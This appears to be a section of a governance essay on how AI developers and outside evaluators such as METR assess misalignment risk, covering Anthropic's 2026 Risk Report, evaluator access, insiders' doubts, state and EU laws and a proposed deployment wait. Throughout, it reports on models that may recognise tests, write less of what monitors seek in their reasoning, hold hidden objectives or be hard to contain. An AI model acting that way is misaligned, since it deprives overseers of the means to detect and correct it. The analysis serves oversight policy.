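The fullest example of a "strong argument" is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026). Its section on misalignment makes eight main claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning abilities to do harm without anyone noticing. Another is that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone undetected. A third is that Anthropic's protections would probably prevent most other kinds of misalignment from causing a catastrophe.

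Four lines of evidence support the claim about undetected misalignment: experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour, the details of how Anthropic trained these models, and tests of the finished models. The first and last may not be independent, which would weaken their combined support. If Anthropic's tests miss some kind of misalignment, they could have missed it in earlier models too. The report also lists as a limitation that models may recognize when they are being tested more often than Anthropic believes.

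According to a security blog's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its estimate of this risk from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's report also discloses lapses. In one, listed in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions. In another, training put pressure on the models' written reasoning, which could teach a model to write down less of what a monitor is looking for.

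METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote that their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

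They also lacked confidence that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one, which casts doubt on the finding of "low" risk itself. Some of the examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly brief. Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could criticise its reasoning but not run their own tests. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and the reviewers say their conclusions did not change before publication.

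Anthropic's policy allows a safety case to rely heavily on a model's limited capabilities while the risk is only plausible. Such a case gets weaker as models become more capable, and greater capability is the usual reason for wanting to give them more autonomy. If METR is right about why the risk was low in July, Anthropic cannot assume that the same argument will work for its next model.

### A threshold of 2 and an estimate of 1.97

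The report's section on automated research had a different problem. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* had already found that the equivalent section of the February report did not adequately support its conclusion, which rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff members.

In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the report added a central estimate of just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report.

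The gap between 1.97 and 2 is about 1.5%, and nobody can measure the pace of AI progress that precisely. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Under Anthropic's policy, crossing the threshold would have required an outside review if the public report left out so much that readers could not judge the conclusion for themselves. It would not have required Anthropic to stop. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can also request a review at any time, but Mowshowitz notes that the Trust had not done so for the August report. Anthropic therefore allowed METR's reviews voluntarily.

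### What outside evaluators can see

METR's access to Anthropic grew quickly in 2026.

| METR's work | What METR could use | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 (September) | Ten business days with the model, scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview | Could review and edit |
| Review of the misalignment case (October) | The internal risk report | Could veto or redact, but did neither |
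| Assessment of AI research (November) | The private risk report and extensive other private data | Could redact, and removed most of the most informative evidence |
| Staff inside Anthropic (from October 15) | Much the same tools and systems as employees | Can require narrow redactions, with no veto |

METR (2026) carried out the September evaluation under an unpaid agreement. It relied mainly on information that Anthropic supplied and ran only a small number of its own tests. Earlier in the year, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* described a broader pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and private information about how the company used and monitored them.

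On October 15 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it was giving six METR staff access like that of its own employees, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. The Japanese article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the six have nearly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessment team, and that the company also provided hardware and office space. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

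In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, so if its agreed scope includes such work, it may eventually provide outside evidence about what happens inside OpenAI's models.

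The public has not received more evidence as evaluators have gained more access. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk but not most of the evidence it found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. This reason is credible and likely to come up again, because details of how AI speeds up research are both the best evidence of danger and the most useful information for competitors. METR was still allowed to disclose that material had been redacted and which of its conclusions depended on that material.

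*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, many social ties to employees of AI companies, and an office in a research centre that also hosts some of them. It argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR as an auditor. It adds that METR, unlike bank examiners, has no regulator behind it, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. This last point seems the strongest, because METR can publish criticism but cannot stop a deployment. The worry that closeness makes METR lenient fits less well with its record, since it publicly found fault with Anthropic's reasoning in February and again in October.

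*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that outsiders would struggle to verify safety cases because companies don't make standardised claims about risk that anyone could confirm or refute. Even an evaluator with full access to a company would lack the specification that verification needs. There are also no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment benchmark may mean only that the model learned in training to do well on it.

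### Doubts inside the companies

Axios reported on November 24, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. Both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and these have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others say training should stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future such models for internal use only.

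OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company may slow down or hold back. This reply is consistent with Anthropic's policy, in which the earliest danger of sabotage comes from models working inside AI companies. An unreleased model has no contact with the public, but it may have access to the code, training data and safety tests of its successor.

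The employees' opinions are not test results, and outsiders cannot examine the experiments behind them, but the employees have seen far more than readers of the published reports. If they are right about containment, the limits around these models already need to be backed by better evidence than the models' good behaviour so far.

### What the laws ask for

By December 2026, several laws required large developers to document how they manage such risks. The American ones are all state laws, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* summarise them.

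| Law | Applies from | What developers must provide | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | A published safety framework, and reports of critical incidents within 15 days | None required in advance |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | A published safety framework, and reports of critical incidents within 72 hours | None required in advance |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Requirements similar to California's and New York's | Independent audit every year from 2028 |
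| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | August 2025 | Model evaluations with adversarial testing, risk assessments and incident reports | The EU's AI Office can demand information and evaluate models |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | December 2027 or August 2028 | Risk management, testing, technical documents and a design that lets people oversee the system | Required only for some uses |

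California's law also protects whistleblowers. It covers companies' internal use of models more directly than most laws do. A large developer's framework must address the risk that a model gets around oversight inside the company, and the developer must regularly send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. In Europe, an amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk uses, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*.

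None of these laws requires a proof, or any other structural evidence, before a developer gives a model more autonomy. The American laws mostly require a company to write down its approach and follow it. GovAI points out that company policies such as Anthropic's were a foundation for this legislation, so the laws also rely on the developer's own judgement. An annual audit can catch a company that ignores its framework, but it gives much less protection if the framework is too weak.

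The document that legally binds a company may also be weaker than the one it advertises. Anthropic's policy says that separate compliance frameworks deal with laws such as SB 53. Calvin complains that Anthropic was the first company to create such a document, and that the document is weaker than the policy and has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei defends this as another case where the company needed flexibility. OpenAI's equivalent, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, applies the parts of its approach that the company considers relevant.

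These laws probably don't determine what evidence the server company needs before giving its agent more autonomy. The company doesn't train frontier models, and restarting the machines behind an ordinary website is unlikely to count as a high-risk use in Europe, so it must set that requirement itself.

### Claims that need more access than verifiers have

Seth and Sankarapu also inventoried 21 governance instruments and found that checking their safety claims would require more access to models than verifiers have. To check that a model has no hidden objective, a verifier would need at least to examine the network's internal workings and how training changed them, but verifiers have mostly had access only to the model's outputs, which the model can control.

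METR's work in 2026 shows how wide this gap can be. Ten business days with a model and a questionnaire may be enough to find out roughly what the model can do, but not what it would do with more freedom, particularly if the evaluator cannot look inside it. Employee-like access narrows the gap at one company, but the tools may then become the limiting factor. Anthropic's interpretability team doesn't consider its methods reliable enough for a primary line of defence, so an outsider with the same tools could hardly certify much more.

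The gap differs from claim to claim. An auditor who wants to check that an agent cannot reach the training code needs the permission policy, the configuration of the surrounding software and the right to attack it. This access is sensitive but technically ordinary, and the auditor could use existing proofs. Regulators who want evidence soon could therefore start by requiring claims about limits on what an agent can do, and specify the access needed to check each one.

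### A proposal to wait

Amodei wants the law to go further, though he opposes a general pause. In September 2026 he called for the leading companies to slow down and to admit evaluators like METR's team, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him. In November he outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories, and let the government block risky training. A company that had built a much stronger model would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

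The wait directly limits autonomy in AI research, and anyone with access to the logs can check whether a company observed it. A company that built a much stronger model every six months would lose the model's help with research for between a third and a half of that time, but evaluators would have months with each model instead of METR's ten business days.

A longer wait improves some kinds of safety evidence much more than others. In 90 days, testers could attack the limits around a model, fix the weaknesses they found and attack again. They could also redo the probes and audits that a new model makes out of date. But they could not stop the model from recognising tests, and its behaviour might look the same after 90 days as it did at the start. The outline's strength therefore depends on what a company must show by the end of the wait, and the government's power to block training matters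 more than the number of days.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). He meant that an industry was shaping regulation to serve itself, which often involves imposing costs that smaller competitors cannot afford. One reason for suspicion is a draft bill that Anthropic shared with Congress, which Calvin says would have overridden significant parts of state law and made it very hard for the federal government to block a company's systems. Compulsory assessments could also favour companies that already employ large safety teams.

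The objection applies less to the waiting period, because waiting would most disadvantage the companies with the strongest models, and Anthropic is one of them. A legislator who shares Sacks's suspicion could keep the requirement but have a public body, rather than the companies, write the safety claims, choose the evaluators and decide when the evidence is good enough.
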